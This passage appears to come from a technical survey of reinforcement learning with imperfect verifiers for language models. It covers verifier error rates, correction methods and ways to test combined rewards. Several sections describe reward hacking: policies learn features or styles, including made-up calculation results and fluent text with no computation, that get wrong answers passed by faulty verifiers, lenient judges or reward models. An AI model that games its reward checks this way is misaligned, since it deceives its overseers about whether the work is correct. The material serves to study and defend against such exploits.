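| 50% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.28 | 0.47 |

So under GRPO, J is a good guide for prompts of medium difficulty and too optimistic for very hard or very easy ones.

### Tests with artificial errors

Rad and colleagues tested the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the verdicts at random. They trained five times at each setting, making two passes through the data each time. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

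| J | FP | FN | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

At J = 0.7, the model made 73% of the gain it made with a perfect verifier. At J = 0, it barely changed, and at a slightly negative J, it lost its ability to solve the problems. The team's theory predicts that as long as J is positive, errors slow learning without changing the final result. At J = 0.5, for example, training would need about twice as many steps. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to test whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the perfect-verifier run.

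False positives do more harm than false negatives at J = 0.3. GRPO's division explains this better than the result Rad and colleagues cite, that late in training the remaining error shrinks faster when there are no false negatives. Their result would favor the runs with only false positives, which did worse. When a policy is right 12.8% of the time, a 70% false negative rate makes passes rare, so GRPO gives each one a large advantage. A 70% false positive rate makes most responses pass, so a pass is weak evidence that a response is right. In groups of eight, the average update is about 25% stronger with the false negatives than with the false positives. False positives give the stronger update once the policy is right more than half the time. This might explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found false negatives more harmful on grade-school mathematics,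 if its models solved most of those problems.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared errors that hit a whole group with errors that hit single responses. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems in groups of 16 and rewarded each program for the share of three unit tests it passed. When they inverted all the test results for a random 20% of groups, the average reward on validation problems stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without errors. At 30% it was two points lower, and at 40% the best result was eight points lower. The validation set has only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

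Errors on single responses lowered the reward more than errors on whole groups. Flipping the verdicts on 10% of responses, or flipping 10% of individual test results, lowered the best reward by three to five points on two models, though with only one or two runs per setting. Flipping the verdicts on 10% of whole groups lowered it by less than one point. J is 0.8 in all these cases, so J alone can't explain the difference.

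One likely reason is that the two types of error affect uniform groups differently. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is J = 1 − 2p times the correct one. If every program in a group fails every test, inversion makes them all pass, so the group still produces no update. With single-response errors at 10%, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 wrong programs passes, and a lone false pass gets an advantage of +3.87. These false updates cancel out over many groups, but they add noise, which J doesn't measure. Real verifiers rarely invert a whole group, so the tolerance at 20% probably overstates what a designer can expect.

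*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), a related study with the same lead author, used real judges instead of artificial errors. It trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with a language-model judge scoring each response against a rubric. Models trained with the inexpensive judge Gemma 4 26B scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models used as references. An even cheaper selection averaged 2.7 points below the best, but 6.2 points below on one medical test set.

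Closer agreement with the reference judges didn't always lead to better training. GPT-oss-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 after training with GPT-oss-20B and 0.46 with Grok 4.20. Training with very weak judges could leave the smallest policy well below its starting score. These results support trying cheap judges, but they provide little evidence about random errors, because the researchers didn't determine what kinds of mistakes the judges made. The reward also combined many criteria, so independent mistakes could partly cancel.

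### Why other studies find larger losses

El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors could reduce accuracy much more. With Dr. GRPO, FP = 10% and FN = 20%, Qwen3-4B's final accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.2% to 39.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell only from 52.8% to 51.0%. J was 0.7 in both cases. Across their settings, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points.

Part of the difference between studies comes from the training budget. If errors only slow learning, a run with a fixed number of steps still ends with lower accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that this accuracy gap persisted as the number of responses per prompt grew. The derivation predicts this for Dr. GRPO, because a larger group estimates the average update more precisely but doesn't undo the shrinkage by J.

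The studies also differ in their use of a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues used one, while Rad and colleagues and the Python study by Plesner and colleagues turned it off. With the penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a weaker reward signal lowers the final accuracy even with unlimited steps. The size of this effect depends on the penalty's weight. For a prompt that the policy solves 30% of the time before training, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula predicts a final success rate of about 59% with the running example's error rates and a penalty weight of 1. With a perfect verifier, the rate would approach 100%. With a weight of 0.1, it would exceed 99.9% in both cases. A weak penalty alone therefore can't explain large losses, and the limited budget probably matters more.

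El Mansouri and colleagues also trained without ratio clipping, which limits how much one update can change a response's probability. Gupta and Joshi point out that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy by about six points when the verifier made errors.

The effect of verifier errors also depends on the model. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to pretraining. Its Qwen models had seen far more mathematical text, and further pretraining on mathematics made a Llama model respond to reinforcement learning more like the Qwen models. But pretraining can't fully explain the differences, because El Mansouri and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B tolerated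 errors much better than Qwen3-4B.

Unlike random errors, a wrong answer key causes the same errors each time its problem comes up. The verifier fails every correct response and passes every response that matches the key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that models trained on truly wrong answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on correct ones. Human annotation errors lowered performance by 5–12% on translating questions into database queries. They also found that some supposedly wrong training sets in earlier work contained correct answers, which had made wrong answers look less harmful than they were. Once the correct answers were removed, improved training algorithms did no better than basic GRPO.

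### How the errors pass through each rule

All the noise experiments above used a single reward signal. The following figures for combined rewards are therefore derivations, not experimental results. Suppose the learned scorer gives correct responses 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.4, whether or not the verifier judged them correctly. The table compares the verifier alone with three combination rules:

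- a gate, with reward verdict × (1 + 0.5 × score)
- a band, with reward 0.9 + 0.2 × score for a pass and −0.1 + 0.2 × score for a fail
- a fallback, which uses the verdict unless every response fails, and then uses the score

| Response | Verifier alone | Gate | Band | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passes (70% of correct) | 1 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 1 |
| Correct, fails (30% of correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
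| Wrong, passes (10% of wrong) | 1 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Wrong, fails (90% of wrong) | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Average for correct responses | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Average for wrong responses | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The gate gives no reward to a correct response that the verifier wrongly fails, and it adds a bonus to a wrong response that passes. A convincing wrong answer with a score of 0.9 gets 1.45 if it passes, more than the 1.40 for a typical correct answer. On average, correct responses get 0.86 more than wrong ones. Without verifier errors the gap would be 1.40, so the gate keeps about 61% of it, nearly the same share as the verifier alone.

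**The band** gives wrongly failed responses a little credit. At J = 0.6, its gap is J + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.68, or 63% of the error-free gap. Verifier errors shrink the verdict's part of the gap but not the scorer's, so the scorer's relative influence grows. This also happens in a weighted sum. With weights of 0.7 on the verdict and 0.3 on the score, the scorer supplies 15% of the gap when the verifier is perfect and 22% at J = 0.6. If the scorer ranks responses badly, this added influence makes the reward worse.

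HERO's rescaling can give more credit than the fixed band to a correct response that the verifier wrongly fails. Suppose a group of four has one correct response that passes, one correct response that the verifier wrongly fails, and two incorrect responses that also fail. With the verifier alone or the gate, all three failed responses get an advantage of −0.58. With HERO and a band half-width of 0.1, the wrongly failed response gets −0.24 and the incorrect ones get −0.73 each. Training still discourages the wrongly failed response, but much less than with the verifier alone or the gate.

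**The fallback** gives a failed response credit only when every other response in the group also fails. The table assumes groups of eight and a prompt the policy solves 30% of the time. The other seven responses then all fail in 10% of cases, so failed responses earn a tenth of their score on average. These raw averages understate the benefit, because GRPO compares rewards only within a group. If the verifier fails all eight responses, but one is correct and scores 0.8 while the seven wrong ones score 0.4, the correct response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone pass would get.

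The benefit is greatest on hard prompts. If the policy solves a prompt only 5% of the time, the other seven responses all fail in 38% of cases. Even so, a scorer that ranked responses perfectly would raise the average update only from 55% to 67% of its error-free size. False positives also keep a fallback like *VeriGate*'s from running. On a prompt that the policy never solves, the fallback would always run with a perfect verifier, but with a 10% false positive rate it runs in only 43% of groups of eight.

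A designer who worries most about false positives could count a response as correct only if both the verifier and a judge pass it. Budianu and Bejar studied this rule with injected errors in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*. They trained with MaxRL, which gives a lone pass in a group of 16 a weight of 15, compared with 3.9 in GRPO, so a false pass on a hard prompt is especially harmful. If the two checks make errors independently, their false positive rates multiply. Adding a judge with FP = 10% and FN = 15% to the verifier in the running example would then lower false positives from 10% to 1% but raise false negatives from 30% to 40.5%, the opposite of a cascade's trade-off. J would fall slightly, from 0.60 to 0.585.

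### Correcting for known error rates

If the designer knows the error rates, training can partly compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces each verdict with an estimate of the true reward:

corrected verdict = (verdict − FP) / J

In the running example, a pass becomes (1 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 1.5, and a fail becomes (0 − 0.1) / 0.6 = −0.167. Correct responses now average 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.167) = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.167) = 0. A perfect verifier would give the same averages, but each verdict is still as unreliable as before.

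The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It weights each response's contribution to the update so that the average update points in the right direction, without restoring its size. Weights with this property are

- FN for a pass, or 0.3 in the example
- −(1 − FN) for a fail, or −0.7

Correct responses then have an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0. Wrong ones have an average weight of 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.6, which is −J. On average, training directly lowers the probability of wrong responses but not of correct ones. Since the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, the correct ones become more likely.

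Both corrections have to come after GRPO normalizes the rewards within each group. Each one only shifts or rescales the verdicts, so normalizing afterward would cancel it, just as it cancels HERO's band width in a uniform group. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this by changing the normalization. They either use the backward correction with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or replace GRPO's divisor with an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without verifier errors.

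According to Gupta and Joshi, training with Cai and colleagues' correction reached 31.2% accuracy under artificial verifier errors, compared with 20.4% without it. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues used reward models as pass/fail verifiers and raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2% in the best case. In code generation, the gains were 1.5 points or less.

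These gains may not come from removing the effect of errors. With a single pair of error rates for all prompts, the backward correction multiplies every Dr. GRPO advantage by 1/J, or 1.67 in the example. This is equivalent to strengthening the reward relative to the KL penalty, which might help even without verifier errors. In one of El Mansouri and colleagues' tests with artificial errors, corrected training reached 71.0%, while training with a perfect verifier reached 65.7%. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but a better balance between reward and penalty could produce the same result. A control run with a perfect verifier and a weaker penalty would help separate the two explanations.

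Another of their comparisons shows how much results can vary by chance. After correcting the verdicts, they divided by the corrected verdicts' standard deviation. By their own argument this should change nothing, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The 3.7-point drop, apparently accidental, is larger than the 2.7 and 2.8 points their full correction gained over uncorrected training in the same experiments.

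A correction can do more in a combined reward, because it changes the verdict's weight relative to the score. In the weighted sum above, replacing the verdict with its corrected value raises the average reward gap between correct and wrong responses from 0.54 to 0.82, the same as with a perfect verifier. GRPO's normalization can't cancel this, because the correction scales up the verdict but not the score. The designer could get the same balance by raising the verdict's weight from 0.7 to about 0.8.

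The backward correction works less well with the gate. It restores the average reward to 1.40 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, but it also makes the corrected verdict negative for every fail. Multiplying that verdict by 1 + 0.5 × score gives a failed response a reward of −0.23 if its score is 0.8 and −0.20 if its score is 0.4. Among failed responses, a higher score therefore lowers the reward, so a correct answer that the verifier wrongly fails gets a lower reward than a typical wrong one. No experiment has tested either combination.

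To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck rejected answers. Suppose the verifier passes 400 of 1,000 responses and the model finds that 120 of the 600 rejected ones are correct. If nearly all the passes are correct too, the false negative rate is about 120 / 520, or 23%. The model could instead overturn rejections, as TinyV does, which would help correct the rewards for individual responses. Using it only to estimate a rate reduces the reward the policy can gain by fooling it.

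### Errors that cluster within a prompt

The corrections use average error rates, but errors often cluster by prompt. Xin found a correlation of 0.53 within groups, based on 24,998 groups of eight mathematics responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B. A smaller sample from a 7-billion-parameter model gave 0.66.

Dr. GRPO's average update still shrinks by J when verifier errors are correlated, as long as the error rates are the same for every prompt. This is because an average doesn't depend on whether errors occur together. The whole-group flips in the Python experiments were perfectly correlated, and training tolerated them well.

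Dividing every update by the overall J can scale updates incorrectly when error rates differ between prompts. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct response on half the prompts but rejects 60% of them on the other half. With the same number of correct responses in each half, FN is 30% overall. If FP is 10% everywhere, J is 0.9 for the first half and 0.3 for the second. Dividing by the overall J of 0.6 scales the updates to 1.5 and 0.5 times their correct size, so prompts in the first half still have three times as much influence as those in the second.

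A prompt can have a negative J. If the checker fails every correct answer to a problem but passes 10% of the wrong ones, J is −0.1, and training makes correct answers less likely. A correction based on the overall error rates then makes this worse. Repairing the checker or dropping the prompt is safer than applying the correction.

Xin's data don't show how common such prompts are. Part of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between prompts. A prompt that the policy never solves can't produce false negatives, while one that it often solves can produce several. About 65% of the groups were uniform, compared with the 9% expected if every prompt had the same pass rate, but differences in difficulty would also create many uniform groups. Xin therefore doesn't claim that the correlation refutes methods that assume errors are independent once the prompt is fixed.

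Estimating separate error rates for different types of answer would handle some of the variation. The correlation was near zero for some types, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.66 for intervals and coordinate pairs. With separate rates, the backward correction would give the two halves in the example equal influence. But each type needs enough labelled responses of its own, and when J is low, a small error in estimating it changes the correction a lot. If the true J is 0.3 and the designer estimates 0.2, the correction makes the updates for that type 50% too large.

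## Errors that depend on the response, and when a model learns to exploit them

Many real errors depend on the response. A checker may accept any number close to the reference, and a judge may be lenient toward a confident tone. If wrong responses with a certain feature pass, the policy can learn to produce that feature instead of solving the problem. Training can't make random errors more common, because they don't depend on the response.

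### How a feature spreads

Suppose a verifier passes every response that has some feature, right or wrong, and makes no other errors. The policy solves 20% of its problems, and 5% of its responses have the feature. The false positive rate is then about 5% and J is 0.95. If these errors were random, training would be about 5% slower. Here, though, a response with the feature always gets a reward of 1, while other responses average 0.2. Under Dr. GRPO, responses with the feature have an average advantage of

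(1 − f) × (1 − p)

where f is the share of responses with the feature and p is the pass rate of the others. In this example it is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the feature becomes more common. A correct solution helps with one problem, but the feature works on all of them, which makes it easier to learn. As it spreads, the false positive rate rises toward 1 and J falls toward 0. Once every response has the feature, every group is uniform and the verifier teaches nothing more.

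The formula also implies that whether the feature becomes dominant depends on how quickly it spreads relative to how quickly the policy learns to solve its problems. If the policy learns to solve 90% of them while the feature is still rare, the feature's advantage drops below 0.1, and the feature may never become dominant.

### When training stalls and when it collapses

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested this by building errors into an accurate verifier. Two models trained for 500 steps on sums of long decimals, and the researchers then measured their accuracy on 500 new problems (in percent):

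| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails correct answers written in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing one chosen word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing a different word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

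The last two verifiers differ only in the word they reward. The first word tended to appear in answers with sound working, so the models kept solving many of the problems. The second came with a style of answer in which the models made up the results of calculations. Training reinforced that style along with the word, and accuracy collapsed.

The paper predicts which outcome a feature will cause from the feature's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses with the feature would get from a perfect verifier. This measures how strongly the feature is associated with correctness, not how much reward the error brings. Suppose one response in each group of four is correct, so correct responses get an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. The feature's conditional advantage is then +0.12 if 30% of responses with the feature are correct, and −0.35 if only 10% are.

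The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that passed any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern:

| Share of responses with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

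The two phrases with negative values were about equally harmful, but only the common one took over. The rare one became less frequent as the model learned to solve the problems. Phrases with positive values spread whether they were common or rare, because correct solutions carried them along, and training stalled once nearly every response passed. Each phrase was tested in only one run, but the broader pattern of stalling and collapse held across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model.

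Moya and colleagues also found that the effect of training on correctness depended on the proportion of passing responses that were wrong at the start. When half were wrong, the share of correct responses fell throughout training. When 30% were wrong, it rose at first and then fell. When 10% were wrong, it rose for as long as they measured it. The pass rate rose in all three cases, so it couldn't be used to tell which policies were getting worse.

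An error that doesn't always occur is harder to exploit. When the harmful word triggered a pass only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy started to collapse but began recovering after about step 100. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses true correctness, so the error's frequency can't change it. A better explanation is that a wrong response that passes half the time is worth producing only while honest attempts pass less often, and these models' honest attempts soon passed more than half the time.

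False negatives were much less harmful than false positives, even when they depended on the response. One verifier failed every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost every correct response. Both models got around the language check and then learned the task, only later than usual. A policy still has to get the answer right to avoid a false negative, but not to exploit a false positive.

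A verifier that makes fewer errors at first can still produce less accurate models. This happened when the researchers narrowed the verifier's tolerance so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value. The one-sided tolerance probably taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### Leaky unit tests that did little harm

These errors were artificial, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors in tests that developers really use. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP problems with either the original tests (about three per problem) or a separate set (about 105 per problem). Zhang chose the main comparison before collecting the data and repeated each run with five seeds.

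The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the larger set, but the model trained with the larger set was only 0.20 points more accurate on new problems, with an upper bound of 0.75. False positives were about as common in the last quarter of training as in the first. They also didn't increase in 800-step runs on two other small models, although the check on one of them could easily have missed a modest rise. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives and confirmed that only 48% were wrong programs.

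The errors probably didn't spread because the wrong programs had no useful feature in common. In the largest cluster of confirmed errors, all 55 programs were different, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. A mistake that gets past one problem's tests doesn't help with the next problem. The errors were also concentrated on problems where samples from the untrained model had revealed weak tests. On those problems, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% elsewhere.

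This is reassuring about small models and short programs, but the result is less precise than it looks. Training improved accuracy on new problems by about two points with either set of tests, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. Repeated training on the same problems could also reinforce particular mistakes. In about 12% of groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantages went to programs that failed the larger test set.

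A lenient judge is easier to exploit because the same weakness can apply to many prompts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often a panel of stronger models rejected the rubric credit that a weak judge had newly given the policy during training. The rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Gupta and Joshi report that the share did not rise with a stronger judge.

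### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

A policy that already makes the mistake a verifier rewards can exploit the error without having to discover it. Zhu and Kang created this situation by replacing the answer keys with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model they then trained. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, because it kept giving answers it already favored. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong keys grew, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than it had before training.

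J is negative on a problem with a wrong key, so training pushes the policy toward its usual mistake. Corrections based on overall error rates can't fix this. With the 30% false negative rate from the earlier example, Cai and colleagues' forward correction would give the usual mistake a weight of 0.3 and every correct answer −0.7. Zhu and Kang tested this correction with half the keys wrong and gave it the true error rates, but it did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO.

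A learned scorer won't help much either if the verifier's verdict has priority. Even if it scores the correct answer highly, a band keeps that answer's reward below the reward for the key's wrong answer, and a gate discards the score. A judge that compares answers with the reference will repeat the key's error. The designer has to correct the key or drop the problem.

### When the policy exploits the scorer

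The policy can also exploit the learned scorer. Tao and colleagues trained a policy on the reward model's score alone, using four sets of mathematics problems:

| Training problems | Average score during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to verify | Rose from below 5 to above 40 by step 150 | About 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100, near zero at step 150 |
| Mixed | Rose past 35 | About 80% at step 100, near zero at step 150 |
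| Easy to verify | Rose more slowly | About 80% by step 120, then stable |
| DAPO (easy to verify) | Rose moderately | Steady at 75–78% |

On the mixed problems, accuracy was still good at step 100, so a designer who stopped testing there would have missed the collapse. The paper's main results don't show it either. In those results, the policy trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone scores 79.6% on MATH500, so that figure must come from before the collapse or from a different run.

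Developers mostly train mathematical reward models on problems with easily checked answers, so the models' scores may be less reliable on other problems. Another possible reason for the collapse is that when a policy can rarely find the correct answer, changing the style of its responses is the easiest way to raise its score.

### Which rules expose the scorer's weaknesses

How much such a scorer distorts a combined reward depends on when the combination rule lets the score affect the reward. Suppose a misleading feature raises one response's score to 1 while the other seven responses in its group score 0.5. The table gives that response's advantage under GRPO. In the mixed group, the response with the feature fails and two others pass. The number in parentheses is the advantage of each other failing response.

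| Rule | All eight fail | Mixed group | All eight pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 0.7 × verdict + 0.3 × score | +2.65 | −0.15 (−0.65) | +2.65 |
| HERO, half-width 0.05 | +2.65 | −0.38 (−0.61) | +2.65 |
| Gate, verdict × (1 + 0.5 × score) | 0 | −0.58 (−0.58) | +2.65 |
| Fallback, score used only if all fail | +2.65 | −0.58 (−0.58) | 0 |

**The sum** is the easiest to exploit, because the feature also helps a response in mixed groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent trained on a plain sum of rewards for correctness and for certain behaviors. At step 1,302, the agent's reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. It argues that changing the weights only moves the problem elsewhere, and recommends a gate. That is right for all-fail groups under GRPO, where dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weights, but in mixed groups a larger weight on the verdict does help.

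With the gate, the feature earns a bonus only in answers that pass, though it may make those answers longer or less clear. If the verifier also has an exploitable error, a wrong answer can earn both the pass and the bonus.

**Bands and fallbacks** reward the feature in all-fail groups as strongly as they reward a lone correct answer. Mixed groups can correct this if the feature makes answers fail more often, but the correction weakens as accuracy drops. If the feature lowers the pass rate from 30% to 5%, the share of all-fail groups of eight rises from about 6% to 66%, and most of the training then depends on the scorer. *VeriGate*'s fallback avoided the collapse caused by optimizing process scores directly, but designers should still monitor the share of all-fail groups.

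Without GRPO's division, HERO would give the response with the feature an advantage of only +0.09 in the all-fail group, about a tenth of what the only passing response in a group would get.

Bands and gates may help when the policy exploits the verifier instead. Once every response passes, the verifier alone provides no training signal, and a fallback like *VeriGate*'s stays off. With a band or a gate, the scorer would still rank the responses, so a scorer that recognizes wrong answers could keep the policy learning. None of the experiments above tested this.

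### Occasional use of a trusted check

If an accurate check is impractical to run at every training step, a designer can use it on some of them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* alternated between a faulty verifier and a perfect one. With errors that had made training stall, using the perfect verifier every 10 steps kept accuracy rising, though more slowly than using it at every step. With the harmful word, the policy still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse took the perfect verifier every second step.

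In most cases the policy kept producing the feature but learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty verifier then passed every response and had no further effect, so nearly all the learning came from the trusted steps. A policy trained this way may look repaired but still depend on regular trusted checks. Moya and colleagues' random audits addressed the problem more directly by penalizing the wrong responses that had passed.

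The designer can also use exploits found in training to improve the check. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which fine-tuning a language-model judge on known exploits cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search still found inputs that made the improved judges pass 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

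## Testing a combined reward before and during training

Fixing a flaw in the reward doesn't undo what a policy has already learned by exploiting it, so the best time to look for flaws is before the first update. A designer can find many of the problems described so far by running stored responses through the reward code. Others appear only as the policy changes, and catching them depends on what the designer logs.

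### Replaying stored responses

The test needs a few hundred groups of responses from the current policy. Each response should come with its verdict, its score and, if the verdict is missing, the reason. The designer passes them through the same function that the trainer will call, then runs four tests within each group:

1. Compare the lowest-rewarded pass with the highest-rewarded fail. No fail should come out ahead.
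2. Compare the lowest-rewarded pass with the highest-rewarded unchecked response. No unchecked response should come out ahead.
3. Delete the verdict of each failed response, mark the answer as unreadable and recompute the reward. It should not rise.
4. Compute the advantages in mixed groups, and count the fails with a positive advantage and the passes with a negative one. Some designers want to reinforce near misses, but they should know how often it happens.

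Deleting verdicts is the strictest test of how a combined reward handles missing checks. A rule can score every unchecked response below every pass and still give a wrong answer more reward for avoiding the check than for failing it.

Stored responses may not include the worst cases. The designer can create them by giving every pass the lowest score the scorer can produce and every fail the highest. If every pass still earns a higher combined reward than every fail, the same will be true for any scores in that range.

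Handwritten responses can test the reward against tricks that the current policy hasn't tried yet. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes 28 such attacks, written before reinforcement learning was used to correct formatting and other faults in a model that already reasoned in Greek. The attacks included an answer with no reasoning, fluent text with no computation, and many numbers meant to confuse the answer parser. One test checked that a response that disobeyed an instruction scored strictly lower than one that obeyed it. Writing the attacks exposed three exploits in the draft reward, which had given full marks to fluent text with no computation.

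Designers can also make test cases from responses known to be correct. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, altered correct actions in ways that should either keep them valid or make them invalid, then checked whether the verifier classified the results correctly. For mathematics, a designer could rewrite 1/2 as 0.5, which should still pass, and as 0.6, which should fail. Designers should also add a test for every exploit found later. In *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online shop for training agents, developers fix each exploit, add a test for it and rerun all these tests at every later calibration.

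Tests like these can't catch an input that is missing during training, because the tester supplies every input by hand. In a pilot run, Kirouane and Petrocheilos' trainer called the reward without its instruction field, so one term was zero for every response, and no error appeared. A scorer's server could also fail without an error by returning 0 for everything. A gate or a band would then become a verifier-only reward, so the trainer should stop if the scores are constant in every group.

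### Injecting faults one at a time

Next, the designer replays the same responses with a deliberate fault and checks that the measurement meant to detect it changes. The figures below assume the verifier from the earlier audit (5% false positives, 15% false negatives, J = 0.80), a pass rate of 30% and groups of eight. The code drops responses without verdicts.

| Fault | What should move | What should stay about the same |
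|---|---|---|
| Remove 5%, 20% or 50% of verdicts at random | Coverage falls. Groups without both a pass and a fail rise from 6% to 7%, 11% or 30% | Error rates among checked responses |
| Turn 10% of passes into fails | False negatives rise to 23.5% | False positives (4.5%) |
| Turn 10% of fails into passes | False positives rise to 14.5% | False negatives (13.5%) |
| Shift or stretch all scores | Depends on the rule | The scorer's AUC within prompts |
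| Shuffle the scores within each group | AUC within prompts falls to about 0.5 | The average and spread of the scores |

Removing verdicts also tests how the code actually handles missing ones. If it counts them as fails, J falls to 0.76, 0.64 or 0.40 instead of staying at 0.80. Both kinds of flip lower J to 0.72, so a designer who logs only J can't tell which kind occurred.

How a combined reward should respond to shifted or rescaled scores depends on the rule that combines them with the verdict. With the sum 0.7 × verdict + 0.3 × score, adding 5 to every score changes no advantage. Multiplying scores between 0 and 1 by 10 lets them contribute as much as 3 points, compared with 0.7 for a pass, so the first ordering test should fail. HERO rescales the scores within each group, so neither change should matter. With the gate verdict × (1 + 0.5 × score), subtracting 5 from every score gives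 passes lower rewards than fails.

Shuffling is a better form of noise than fresh random numbers because it keeps the original scores. Only their connection to the responses disappears.

Replay can't show how the policy will react to a fault, so testing that requires short training runs. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 779 runs on an arithmetic-style task and injected one of 16 faults into nearly all of them. They varied each fault's strength and made some faults intermittent, gradual or delayed. Faults such as empty responses clearly changed the reward and response length. Unstable advantages, which a noisy scorer could cause in uniform groups, looked much closer to normal training on the usual curves. An automatic detector reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms) of 88% on obvious faults and 74% on subtle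 ones.

Faults can also arise between the program that produces a reward and the one that trains on it. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, corrupted observations, actions and rewards in simulated robot-control tasks. Unless every value was wrong, a threshold on the learning curve caught at most one faulty run in ten. When they recorded each step in both programs and compared the records, they caught all 585 faulty runs they tested this way. Keeping these records added about 3% to training time on one task.

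Most of these faults barely hurt the final policy, but in a comparison of two reward rules, a fault in one run could be mistaken for a difference between the rules. The equivalent for a language model is to save each verdict and score where the checker and scorer produce them, then compare these saved values with the ones the trainer used.

### Baselines that isolate the combination

A combined reward can beat a verifier for reasons unrelated to the combination. Four baselines help to separate them:

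| Baseline | What a comparison with the full rule tests |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | Whether adding the scorer helps |
| Scorer only | Whether the verifier still contributes |
| Plain sum | Whether the structure of the rule matters |
| The same gate or band with random scores | Whether the scores carry useful information |

All runs should use the same prompts, data order and number of steps. A second verifier-only run could use the scorer's share of compute for extra samples. Masud and colleagues also recommend varying the weights and removing each component in turn, judging the result by final performance instead of the combined reward.

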